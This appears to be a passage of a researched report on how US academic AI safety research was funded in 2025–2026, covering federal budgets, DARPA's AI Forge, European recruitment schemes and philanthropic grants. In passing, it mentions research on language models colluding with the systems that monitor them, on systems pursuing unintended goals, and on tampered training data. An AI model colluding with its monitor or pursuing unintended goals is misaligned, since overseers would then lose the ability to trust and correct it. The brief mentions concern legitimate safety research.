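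Earmarks accounted for $663 million of the $690 million increase in NIST's FY2026 budget. Most of the rest was for buildings. Funding for NIST's laboratories, which covers its AI research, fell by about $13 million, or 1.5%, before inflation. An earmark could pay for AI research at a university, but the budget slides don't break down the earmarks by subject.

The proposed $325 million cut was also less of a threat to AI research than it might appear, because more than half of it, $175 million, would have come from closing a programme that advises manufacturers. The laboratories would have lost the other $150 million. That was still a serious loss, and NIST could have protected AI only by cutting other areas more.

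For FY2027, the administration requested $729 million for the laboratories, 14% less than in FY2026. Within that smaller budget, it wanted to increase CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The extra money would support tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. This was the administration's clearest attempt to get more money for AI safety research in the narrow sense, although it described the goals as innovation and American dominance.

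The House proposal would give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested, which could make it harder to fund CAISI's increase. Congress had not agreed on a final FY2027 budget by early December.

Even if CAISI gets the full $28 million, universities may not notice much difference. The money could help the centre hire staff and test more models, but the slides give no figure for outside researchers. CAISI's current $11 million is slightly more than SLES offered in each of its two years, but SLES funded university projects, while CAISI has to run a government testing centre.

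### How AI Forge chooses and funds research

AI Forge began as a recommendation in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead the work with CAISI and NSF. The plan set policy but could not provide new money on its own.

In January 2026, AI Forge brought together eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on research problems. DARPA and NSF announced the programme on 1 June, almost a year after the Action Plan and 20 months after the last year of SLES funding ended.

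DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, justifies public funding much as the NSF workshop participants did, by pointing to problems that companies neglect. But it focuses on what the armed forces need, such as AI that is dependable when lives are at stake and events move too fast for normal human supervision.

The guide sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

- Interpretability includes finding which processes inside a model caused a decision, and tracing failures that emerge only after a long series of steps. Another challenge is to automate explanations without producing ones that sound convincing but misrepresent what the model did.
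- Control means helping people specify what an AI system should do, keep it within agreed limits and correct it when necessary, including as systems become more capable.
- Adversarial robustness means keeping a system reliable when someone is trying to manipulate it. The challenges include tampered training data, attackers who adapt their methods, and tests that measure security realistically.

Much of this is AI safety research in the narrow sense. Like the SLES call, the guide discusses systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend.

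A university has to join a forum before it can compete for money. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for information from universities. In August 2026, *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions. They included Columbia, Harvard, UCLA and Berkeley, whose earlier disputes with the government had not kept them out. Stanford and Princeton were not listed.

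Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. Professors submit a five-page summary, and the programme's Governing Council chooses some of them to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The council then selects the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university. The teams have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate their results to the council.

In its request for information, DARPA described awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more and expected to make several a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including the university's indirect costs. Applicants had to estimate their computing needs separately, so cloud computing did not come out of the main budget. This could help groups like Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley, which has used philanthropic money to buy computing.

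DARPA's announcements do not give a total budget for AI Forge. If "several" means five awards of $1.5 million, the programme would spend $7.5 million a year, the same as the federal share of SLES. With ten awards, it would spend $15 million. If all 129 universities applied for five awards, about one in 26 would succeed.

A listing by Granted AI, a commercial grant directory, gave the first-round deadline as 24 August 2026. The programme's website still showed no active projects that month, as expected so close to the deadline. By late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* described a second round, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a new area called AI assurance. That area includes checking scientific results from AI systems that surpass human experts.

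There is no public evidence that a university had received AI Forge money by early December. Riverside Research may have signed a subcontract that hasn't been announced, but AI Forge money can't yet be counted as replacing lost grants.

### Larger awards than SLES, but for one year

AI Forge offers a research group more money per year than SLES did, but for a much shorter time. The table compares SLES with the first round of AI Forge.

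| | SLES | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define what safety means for an AI system and show that the system meets that definition | Make AI understandable, controllable and secure for national security |
| Maximum award | $800,000 or $1.5 million | $1.5 million, with computing estimated separately |
| Duration | Three or four years | 12 months |
| Maximum per year | About $267,000 or $375,000 | $1.5 million |
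| Total programme funding | $20 million over two years, a quarter of it philanthropic | No published total |
| Choice of subject | Broad, but not security against adversaries | One of 15 set challenges, including security against adversaries |
| Eligibility | Universities applied for professors; NSF grants normally have no citizenship rule for lead researchers | US universities and military academies; lead researchers must be citizens or permanent residents |
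| Openness of results | Researchers could normally publish | Fundamental research, with permissive open-source licences expected |

A one-year award would suit a team that already has the right people. It could pay a postdoc to test an interpretability method on a much larger model than the laboratory could normally afford. It would be a poor way to fund a new doctoral student, who needs about five years of support. New AI Forge competitions should open about every six months, but the challenges may change each time, so a professor can't count on a second award to continue the same work.

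Each university can submit only one summary per round, so a researcher at CHAI might have to compete with other Berkeley groups just to apply. The limit helps smaller universities because a large one can't submit 20 proposals, but the Governing Council could still choose the most famous applicants.

The citizenship rules would also exclude some professors from leading projects. Foreign students and researchers can take other roles but need approval before the pitch stage. Even permanent residents must submit a written justification and identity documents. These rules matter in computer science because many doctoral students at US universities come from abroad.

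AI Forge does not require the research to be secret. It treats projects as fundamental research and encourages the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use and modify software freely. A method that helps a military operator understand a model could therefore also help a civilian laboratory.

### How much AI Forge restores, and for whom

The case that AI Forge restores federal support is strongest for researchers who study large models, because the programme lists their research topics, offers them computing, and promises access to AI companies' models and staff. Matthew Marge, the DARPA official in charge, said in NSF's launch announcement that some research needs both the companies' scale and the universities' deeper work, and that neither can easily provide both. Military funding would not be new to the field, since Stuart Russell had a DARPA grant when he founded CHAI.

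Researchers who work on fairness or AI's effects on society have much less to gain from AI Forge. None of its 15 challenges is about discrimination, employment or public trust, so a project on bias in hiring software would not qualify. The programme therefore does not replace losses such as UCLA's $9 million defence grant for equitable AI.

The military purpose could also limit the safety questions that researchers ask. The programme's founders hope its research will speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. One of its challenges is based on the assumption that the military benefits of systems that keep learning after deployment outweigh the risks, which an independent safety researcher might want to investigate. A system that reliably follows its operator's instructions may still be dangerous to everyone else.

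Oliver Habryka's worry that government money distorts AI safety research seems more relevant to AI Forge than to SLES, whose applicants chose which system to study. AI Forge applicants have to address a problem that companies and security agencies helped to select. They must then satisfy a council that judges their progress within a year. Some alignment researchers already work on those problems and would change little, but others might drop a more important question because it does not fit.

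AI Forge supports part of the administration's argument that it moved money to national priorities. The programme shows that officials are interested in interpretability and control, and its plans are more specific than the promises to protect AI. But there is not yet evidence that its money has reached universities, and short awards to a few teams would not replace steady grants for training researchers.

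The National AI Research Institutes are a second, more conventional source of new money. NSF announced $100 million for five institutes and their hub in July 2025. An even split would give each about $17 million, far more than an AI Forge award. TRAILS, another institute in the national programme, shows that such institutes can support trustworthy AI research. One subject of the 2025 awards, human-AI collaboration, could include work on making AI assistants more trustworthy, but NSF did not say how much of the $100 million was for safety research in either sense.

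## Whether European recruitment schemes attracted AI safety researchers

The European Union and its member states began recruiting American scientists in spring 2025. By September 2026, the European Research Council and the French government had selected 70 researchers who were working in the United States. Neither identified any of the 70 as an AI safety researcher in its published results.

Probably very few AI safety researchers moved to Europe through these recruitment schemes. Some may have done so without being identified, since the results include little information about individual winners, and others may have moved without using a scheme.

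### What Choose Europe for Science offers

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced Choose Europe for Science in May 2025 with €500 million in funding. By February 2026 this had grown to nearly €900 million, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Over 100 national and regional initiatives aim to attract global research talent* (2026). Several EU programmes, each with its own rules, use the money to fund research grants, professorships and postdoctoral jobs.

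The main attraction for an established academic is a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers of any nationality to pursue their own ideas. Starting grants give early-career researchers up to €1.5 million over five years. Consolidator grants go to mid-career researchers, and advanced grants of up to €2.5 million go to senior ones. Winners work at a host institution in the EU or an associated country, such as the UK or Switzerland.

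ERC grant winners who move to Europe can request up to €2 million more to set up a laboratory or team. The ERC doubled this limit from €1 million in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *US representation almost doubles among ERC team grant winners*. A researcher who moved from Berkeley on a starting grant could therefore receive up to €3.5 million in total. Scientists anywhere outside Europe can request the extra money, but Cursor's *More and more American researchers want to move to Europe* described the offer as aimed mainly at Americans.

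European Research Council (ERC) grants are slow to arrive. *ERC Starting Grants* (2026), published by the council, announced one round's winners on 3 September 2026 and gave 14 October as the deadline for the next. If that round follows the same schedule, applicants will hear in September 2027, and the winners will then have to move. The ERC opened another scheme, ERC Plus Grants, in June 2026, probably too late to have brought anyone to Europe yet.

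The EU has a pilot scheme for postdocs within the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA), its programme for research training and mobility. Universities apply for EU money, and those that succeed advertise posts, hire postdocs and offer them a route to longer-term work. Institutions submitted 58 proposals and the Commission chose 16, according to the programme's *MSCA funds 16 projects to strengthen long-term research careers in Europe*.

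The pilot's first job advertisements were due between September 2026 and early 2027. A postdoc who lost a US job when NSF began terminating grants would have waited at least 17 months to see one. Agence Europe's *‘Choose Europe for Science’ initiative* (2026) put the pilot's budget at €20 million, about 2% of the Choose Europe total. The pilot's target fields include AI, robotics, biomedicine and climate.

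National governments run their own schemes too. ERA Portal Austria reported 101 national and regional schemes by February 2026, up from 65 in May 2025, together worth at least €1 billion. They range from short fellowships to tenure-track jobs. Researchers already in the EU can also apply, so only part of the €1 billion will bring in people from outside the EU.

The French government launched one of the best-documented schemes, Choose France for Science, on 5 May 2025. It has €100 million and shares the cost of each project with other funders, according to Campus France's *Choose France for Science*. The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space's *The Choose France for Science programme* (2026) describes it as open to all disciplines, both for people who can't continue their careers where they are and for postdocs and established scientists with promising projects. It moved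 much faster than the EU schemes, and a jury had chosen the first 33 winners by 24 November 2025.

### Interest, applications, awards and moves

Reports about scientists leaving the United States often mix up people who are interested in moving, people who apply, people who win an award and people who move. Each group can be much smaller than the one before. By 19 January 2026, researchers had started more than 2,000 applications to the French scheme but submitted only 119, of which the jury had chosen 46, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026).

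Nature's 2025 reader poll on leaving the United States is better evidence of how scientists felt than of how many would leave. Readers chose whether to respond, so those most worried about the cuts were probably overrepresented. Respondents could also say they were considering a move without having found a job or persuaded their family.

In one round of ERC calls, applications from the United States increased by 120%, compared with 17% for applications overall. These figures come from a Nature article that mapto quoted in *Mass migration of US scientists to Europe*, an online post whose title goes well beyond the evidence. When asked how large the drain of scientists was, mapto replied that it would depend on whether the extra applications led to more awards.

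Some of those awards have since been granted. The table shows the latest results for the main schemes, with the previous year's figures in brackets.

| Scheme | Applications | Awards | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC advanced grants, June 2026 | 164 from outside Europe (44) | 13 to people outside Europe (4), 9 of them in the US | No published count |
| ERC starting grants, September 2026 | 169 from the US (116) | 21 to people outside Europe (11), 20 of them in the US | No published count |
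| Choose France for Science, January 2026 | 119 | 46, of which 41 to people in the US | No published count |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie pilot, April 2026 | 58, from institutions | 16 projects | First posts advertised from September 2026 |

Applications increased most among senior researchers. Applications from outside Europe for advanced grants almost quadrupled, while total applications rose by 31%, according to the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants* (2026). Among early-career researchers, applications from the United States rose by 46%, compared with 22% overall. But the 2026 consolidator call drew 3,060 applications from all countries, 2% fewer than the year before, according to the Horizon Europe Office in Ukraine's *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*.

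Times Higher Education's *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026) reported that the success rate for starting grants fell from 12.2% to 8.8%, because more people applied and the ERC made 57 fewer awards. Of the 169 applicants in the United States, 20 won grants, a better-than-average success rate of about 12%.

The ERC chose 34 people from outside Europe in the two competitions, compared with 15 in the previous round. On the ERC's usual schedule, researchers applied for the earlier round in 2024, before the cuts, so it is a reasonable baseline. The number more than doubled, but the increase of 19 people is tiny compared with the number of scientists who lost grants. The increase also covers all fields and includes a few people from Canada and Australia.

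Winning a grant also does not necessarily mean that a researcher has moved. When the ERC announced the starting grants, the EU's research commissioner said the 21 overseas winners planned to relocate. Seven of the 13 overseas winners of advanced grants had asked for money to set up a European laboratory. The ERC's Synergy Grants, which fund teams of two to four lead researchers, allow one lead researcher per team to be based outside Europe, so some winners may not have to move. The near doubling of the US share among Synergy winners is therefore poor evidence of emigration.

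The clearest figures on arrivals come from individual universities. ERA Portal Austria reported that Aix-Marseille University had hosted around 60 international researchers under its Safe Place for Science programme, and that the Vrije Universiteit Brussel had recruited 12 from abroad. In the second half of 2025, Germany's Global Minds Initiative selected 166 researchers and Austria's APART-USA awarded 25 fellowships. Adding these figures together would be wrong because Aix-Marseille is also hosting 12 of the French scheme's winners, so some people may be counted twice, and the German figure may include researchers from many countries.

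### How many were Europeans returning

Many of the people moving from the United States to Europe are Europeans. Campus France counted 19 Americans and 13 French citizens among the 46 winners of the French scheme. The French Ministry of Higher Education, Research and Space's *Profil des 33 premiers lauréats* (2025) reports that 15 of the first 33 winners were American, eight were French, and seven came from Germany, Italy, Poland or Sweden. The first 33 therefore included as many EU citizens as Americans.

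The ERC has not published a similar breakdown for its overseas winners. When it announced the starting grants, it said that "several European researchers" who had applied from elsewhere would now move to Europe. Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026) cited a CNN count of at least 85 scientists who left the United States for China in 2025, most of whom were likewise returning to their country of birth.

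An American laboratory loses as much when a European researcher returns home as when an American emigrates, but the distinction matters for working out whether the cuts caused the departure. European postdocs often go to the United States for a few years and then look for a permanent job at home, so some would have left without any cuts. Others may have planned to stay until their funding became uncertain, and nationality alone isn't enough to tell the two groups apart.

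The winners' home universities are better evidence that the cuts played a part. Eight of the 41 winners from the United States came from Columbia, whose funding the government had frozen, and four came from UCLA. The PIE News reported that Columbia had laid off almost 180 employees before it settled with the government. But only one winner came from Harvard, which lost far more federal money than Columbia. Harvard covered part of its researchers' losses, which may have helped keep them there, but with numbers this small the difference could also be due to chance.

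### AI safety projects among the winners

The European Research Council (ERC) publishes the title of every project it funds, which allows a rough check for AI safety research. Its *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) has 421 projects, and its *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026), which covers the awards announced in June 2026, has 319. None of the 740 titles clearly describes technical AI safety research in the narrow sense. The closest projects are listed below, classified by title alone.

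| Researcher and host | Subject | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Gorwa, WZB Berlin Social Science Center | The politics and practice of AI "alignment" | Social science about AI safety, possibly narrow |
| Michael Hahn, Saarland University | Reliable reasoning in language models | Trustworthy AI |
| Vincent Fortuin, University of Technology Nuremberg | Reliable AI that learns from small amounts of data | Trustworthy AI |
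| Ryan Cotterell, ETH Zurich | How language models compute and generalise | Possibly trustworthy AI, through interpretability |
| Haggai Maron, Technion | Learning from the weights and internal representations of trained models | Possibly trustworthy AI, through interpretability |
| Lars Lindemann, ETH Zurich | Robustness of time-critical systems, including groups of autonomous machines | Probably trustworthy AI |
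| Martina Maggio, Saarland University | Robustness of cyber-physical systems to failures | Trustworthy AI only if the systems use AI |
| Gaël Le Mens, Pompeu Fabra University | How general-purpose AI changes the way people form beliefs | Neither, because it studies AI's effects on people |

Only Gorwa's project title mentions AI alignment. The project falls under the ERC's panel on institutions, governance and legal systems, so it is probably a study of how companies and governments handle alignment. Such work could still help prevent severe harm. Le Mens and Maggio won advanced grants, and the other six won starting grants.

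Counting safety projects by title can include unrelated projects and miss relevant ones. The only title with the word "trustworthy" belongs to a project on AI predictions of extreme rainfall. A project with a more general title, such as Dominik Baumann's on reinforcement learning at Aalto University in Finland, could include safety work. Reading all the project summaries would give a better count, though safety projects would probably still be a small part of the total.

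More importantly, the lists do not show which winners moved, because they give each person's European host at the time of application but not where the person was working. Cotterell could have been at ETH Zurich for years or applied from an American university, and the entry would be the same. The eight projects above therefore can't be counted as cases of emigration without checking the researchers' careers.

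The ERC's computer science panel chose 22 of the 421 starting grants and 16 of the 319 advanced grants, about 5% of the total. If the 34 overseas winners had the same mix of subjects as everyone else, about two of them were computer scientists, and the increase of 19 over the previous year included about one. The true number could be higher, because some AI researchers apply through other panels, as Gorwa and Lindemann did, and Americans may be more likely than other applicants to work on AI. But even if it were three times as high, most of these computer scientists would probably work on something other than safety.

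The French results give only an upper limit on the number of AI safety researchers among the winners, because the ministry's profiles include no names or project titles. Among the first 33 winners, health research was the largest of seven categories, at 37%, and no other category had more than 21%. At most seven people were therefore in "digital and artificial intelligence", which also covers research unrelated to AI. FAS estimated that trustworthy AI made up 10% to 15% of CISE's AI funding. If the same share applied to these seven people, about one at most would work on trustworthy AI, and perhaps none on AI safety in the narrow sense.

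These results therefore include no confirmed case of an AI safety academic leaving a US university for Europe after the cuts began, and no reasons for such a move. The actual number is unknown. An assistant professor who took an ordinary job at Oxford or ETH Zurich in 2025 without applying for a recruitment grant, for example, would not appear in any of these figures.

### Why few may have moved

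The simplest explanation for a low number of recruits is that the cuts pushed few AI safety researchers to leave. CHAI's main grant came from Open Philanthropy, and the two SLES awards that NSF probably interrupted were probably restored. A climate scientist whose whole programme had ended had a much stronger reason to leave the country than a Berkeley student with a philanthropic stipend.

Safety researchers who did want to leave a university also had other choices in the United States, such as AI companies, which can offer high pay, early access to new models and far more computing than a university can. An ERC starting grant of €1.5 million over five years comes to €300,000 a year for a team, including its students and equipment. Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley received $2.6 million over three years for computing alone. The extra €2 million for researchers who move to Europe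 would narrow that gap but not match what a leading company spends.

Researchers can also work on safety at independent nonprofits instead of joining an AI company. Taking a job at a nonprofit in Berkeley does not require a visa for a new country or a new school for their children. European funding does not always require a move either, since the UK's Alignment Project can pay researchers where they are.

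These alternatives probably matter a lot, but the evidence is indirect. Kyunghyun Cho predicted that cuts would push more new PhDs into industry, and the market for AI skills makes that plausible. A survey of safety researchers who left US universities would show how many had considered Europe and turned it down.

Slow application procedures partly explain the low number for the EU schemes, especially in the first year. Someone whose grant ended in April 2025 could apply to the ERC that year but would not have heard back until June or September 2026. UCLA, by contrast, got its NSF grants back after about three weeks. A doctoral student with no stipend can't wait a year for a decision, and in any case would need a professor with a grant to hire them. Slowness is a weaker explanation for the French scheme, which picked its first winners within seven months and still had at most seven winners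 in digital technology and AI.

If few AI safety researchers won funding from these schemes, it was probably because few applied. France's winners lean towards biomedicine and climate, and the ministry highlighted the strong appeal of climate research when it described all 46. But the French scheme accepts any discipline, so its results may reflect who applied. The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2026 Statistics* (2026) explains that the ERC divides its budget among panels according to how much money their applicants request, which gives each field a similar success rate. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie pilot explicitly includes AI.

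A shortage of European groups to join could be a more serious obstacle. An interpretability researcher needs colleagues who can judge the work, students who want to do it and access to large models. The ERC lists contain very few projects close to AI safety, but this is weak evidence that Europe has few safety groups, because European safety researchers may get their money from governments and donors instead, as many American ones do.

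### What could attract them to Europe

For some researchers, Europe has clear advantages over what the US government was offering in 2026. An ERC starting grant can support a doctoral student almost to the end of a degree and lets the winner choose the subject, while AI Forge does neither. A Chinese or Indian professor on a temporary US visa could also lead an ERC project but can't lead an AI Forge one.

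Britain may be the strongest draw. In the tally of AI safety grants described earlier, its government provided far more than NSF. British universities can also host ERC grants. Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* (2026) reported that they won 62 of the latest 319 advanced grants, more than universities in any other country. A safety researcher who moved to Britain could therefore apply for both European and British money.

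ETH Zurich is another plausible destination. It hosts two of the eight projects in the table, and its researchers can apply for ERC grants even though Switzerland is outside the EU. Some of its researchers study language models, and others study the robustness of autonomous systems.

One senior researcher's move could matter more than a count of individuals would show. The ERC expects its 319 advanced grants to create more than 3,000 jobs in the winners' teams, or about nine per grant, compared with about six per starting grant. If a professor of AI safety moved with an advanced grant, the new team could be as large as a typical academic laboratory, and some of its members might come from the professor's previous laboratory.

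These advantages have not yet led to a visible migration. They may have more effect if US funding stays uncertain, because moving takes time. A professor who began looking in autumn 2025 might not start a new job until 2027, after finding a host, winning a grant and letting current students finish.

### Data that would settle the question

The ERC could answer part of the question from its records. It counts the applicants and winners who live outside Europe, and it assigns every proposal to a subject panel. Combining these data would show how many computer scientists applied from the United States before and after the cuts. The French ministry could publish its winners' project titles, as the ERC does.

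Neither would cover people who moved without a scheme. To find them, someone could list the professors, postdocs and doctoral students in US academic AI safety groups in January 2025, then check their websites and CVs to see where they were working two years later. Repeating this for January 2022 would show how many people moved to Europe before the cuts. If four of 300 people had moved in the earlier period and 12 of 300 in the later one, the rise would suggest that something had changed. Interviews with the 12 could establish whether their main reason was the federal cuts, a better job or family.

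The study should also record who went to companies and nonprofits. If 60 of the 300 had left for AI companies and 12 for Europe, foreign recruitment would be a minor part of the losses from universities. The study should treat the broad and narrow fields separately, because a fairness researcher who lost a federal grant and an alignment researcher supported by a donor had different reasons to leave.

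Universities are due to advertise the first posts from the Marie Skłodowska-Curie pilot on EURAXESS, the EU's research jobs website, until early 2027. It will then be possible to count how many are for AI safety and, later, how many go to people from the United States. The next call for institutions opens on 8 December 2026.

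## Whether philanthropy and other funders replaced the lost money

Donors increased their giving to AI safety in 2025 by much more than the field probably lost in federal grants, and they planned a far larger increase for 2026. The reasons they gave were unrelated to the science cuts. Their largest known grants went to independent organisations, and few donors publish what share of their funding goes to universities.

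More money for the field does not necessarily help the people who lost grants. Suppose NSF ends a $400,000 grant to a professor who studies reliable robots at a state university, and a donor then gives $4 million to a nonprofit that studies deception in language models. The field has gained ten times what it lost, but the professor still can't pay a doctoral student. To replace a lost grant fully, new funding would have to pass four tests:

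- It provides as much money.
- It goes to the same universities.
- It pays for the same kind of research.
- It lasts as long as the original grant would have.

### Bridge grants from science foundations

Philanthropy is too small to replace federal funding across all of science. Foundations and other nonprofits directly provided about 15% of the nearly $115 billion that US universities and nonprofit institutes received for basic and applied research in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). Harvey Fineberg, the retired president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, said foundations can fill small funding gaps but not large ones.

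Several foundations filled gaps. The Moore Foundation set aside $55 million in 2025 for about 400 postdocs, or roughly $137,500 each. The University of Washington used its $2.5 million share to support 16 postdocs for nine to 24 months. The Simons Foundation is giving research institutions in New York state $45 million to hire 55 junior professors, because many universities had stopped hiring.

Other foundations helped people whose work had already stopped. The Kavli Foundation runs a fellowship programme for scientists whose research has been disrupted, and is expanding it from five places to as many as 20. The programme earlier helped Ukrainian scientists displaced by the war. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement gave $800,000 to 11 of its current and past grant holders who had lost federal money or were still waiting for it. That averages about $73,000 each, perhaps enough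 to employ one postdoc for a year.

These bridge grants keep people at the same universities, often on the same projects, but they fall well short of the lost federal funding in amount and duration. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Physics Today that federal agencies renew funding for good work, whereas foundations tend to stop once a researcher has proved an idea.

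AI safety researchers may have received little of this money. The Simons professorships are in mathematics, physics, neuroscience, and ecology and evolution. Moore's postdocs work in 25 fields, which could include computer science. But Andrew Feig of the Research Corporation named AI as one of the few subjects the administration still wanted to fund, so a foundation looking for neglected fields had less reason to choose AI.

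### How fast giving to AI safety grew

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, increased its grants for technical research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

That $111 million increase is almost 15 times the annual federal share of SLES and more than twice the $34–51 million a year that CISE probably spent on all trustworthy AI research.

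A stricter definition of AI safety gives smaller numbers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects from the same funder in 2024, roughly a quarter of the $46 million. (Transformer, a news outlet, discloses that this funder is its main donor.) If the same fraction applied in 2025, spending on those subjects would have grown by about $29 million, still almost four times the annual federal share of SLES.

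Growth then accelerated. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a broader total that includes security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the research community) as well as technical safety. This total rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and the organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

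The table shows estimates for six funders from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest compiled in 2026.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Share to universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | No published figure |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | No published figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | No published figure |
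| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | No published figure |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Most of the 2025 money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No published figure |

The $400 million for Coefficient comes from its public grant lists. It is higher than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, perhaps because the lists include AI policy grants. For Longview, which advises wealthy donors, the digest's compiler doubled the growth in its running total during the first half of 2026, from $89 million to $266 million. A few big grants early in the year would make that forecast much too high. Some money may also be counted twice, because these funders sometimes support one another's programmes.

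Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, told job applicants that it planned to give $100 million in 2026. Its AI interests are preventing misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the possible welfare of AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, expected to give between $20 million and $40 million, roughly the same as before.

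The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain figure. The foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation's biggest recent announcements were for other causes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million in grants to nonprofits and universities for biological and medical datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits.

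### How much reached universities

Universities would have needed about 5% of Coefficient's $157 million in technical grants to match the yearly federal spending on SLES, and about 22% to match the lower estimate for all of CISE's trustworthy AI research. It seems very likely that they received at least 5%, but whether they received 22% is harder to judge without a list of the grants by type of institution.

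Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited academics to apply for grants in early 2025. It offered about $40 million in total, with individual grants typically expected to range from $50,000 to $5 million. New professors could ask for money to start a laboratory, and doctoral students could ask for computing. Nonprofits could also apply, so universities might not receive all of the $40 million.

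Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) reports more than $800,000 from Coefficient for research that includes unintended behaviour by AI agents and possible collusion between a language model and the system monitoring it. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, gave Ohio State researchers another $500,000 and $92,364. The total of about $1.4 million is close to the maximum for a larger SLES award. Ohio State is a big public university outside the few famous AI safety centres, so donors are funding work beyond Berkeley and Stanford.

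Schmidt Sciences is smaller than Coefficient but gives more of its AI safety money to academics. Its *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects, averaging about $370,000 each. The winners included Arvind Narayanan at Princeton and two computer scientists at the University of Illinois (Adams, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, 2025). Princeton and Illinois both had projects in the first round of SLES, so some of this money reached universities that had depended on NSF for safety research.

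Foreign universities also received some of this money, so a worldwide total overstates what American laboratories received. Yoshua Bengio's project at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, was one of the 27 that Schmidt funded. In December 2025, researchers at two Canadian universities won $412,500 over two years from Coefficient to make AI agents more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

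### The Alignment Project

Some of the new money for American academics came from abroad. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and donors. By the time the project chose its first 60 grant recipients, the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

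At least four of the 60 projects involve researchers at US universities:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.
- Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford is working on a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.
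- John Duchi leads a Stanford team that is studying what data an AI system needs to learn people's honest preferences.

The institute described the first two projects, and Stanford's *MS&E faculty among AI alignment project awardees* described the others. The count of four is a minimum because it includes only projects in these two announcements. If each received the average award of £450,000, the four awards would total about $2.4 million.

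All four are AI safety research in the narrow sense, and the three universities are among the richest in the country. These awards therefore do little to answer Margaret Martonosi's objection that private science funding favours a few well-known universities. The programme's winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. They include LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, where the money pays for five researchers for two years.

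It is also unclear how long this funding will continue. The announcement of the first winners promised another round in summer 2026. But the programme's page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. A professor with one of the first awards can finish that project but can't count on a second award, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

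### Where the largest grants went

Coefficient's biggest grants of 2026 went to organisations outside universities. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when it launched the Alignment Project. That grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire budget. Coefficient also committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three commitments total about $298 million.

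FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, secured more than $30 million, about twice what the federal government contributed to SLES over the life of the programme. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the funders that committed money in 2025. FAR.AI planned to use the money to double its research team from 15 to more than 30, start a group on AI governance, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops.

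A little of the money given to nonprofits reaches universities. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded by a separate $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for research on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than people. However, FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by trusted experts, because it lacks the staff to evaluate everyone. A professor who has just lost an NSF grant and has no contacts in the field would struggle to get one of these grants.

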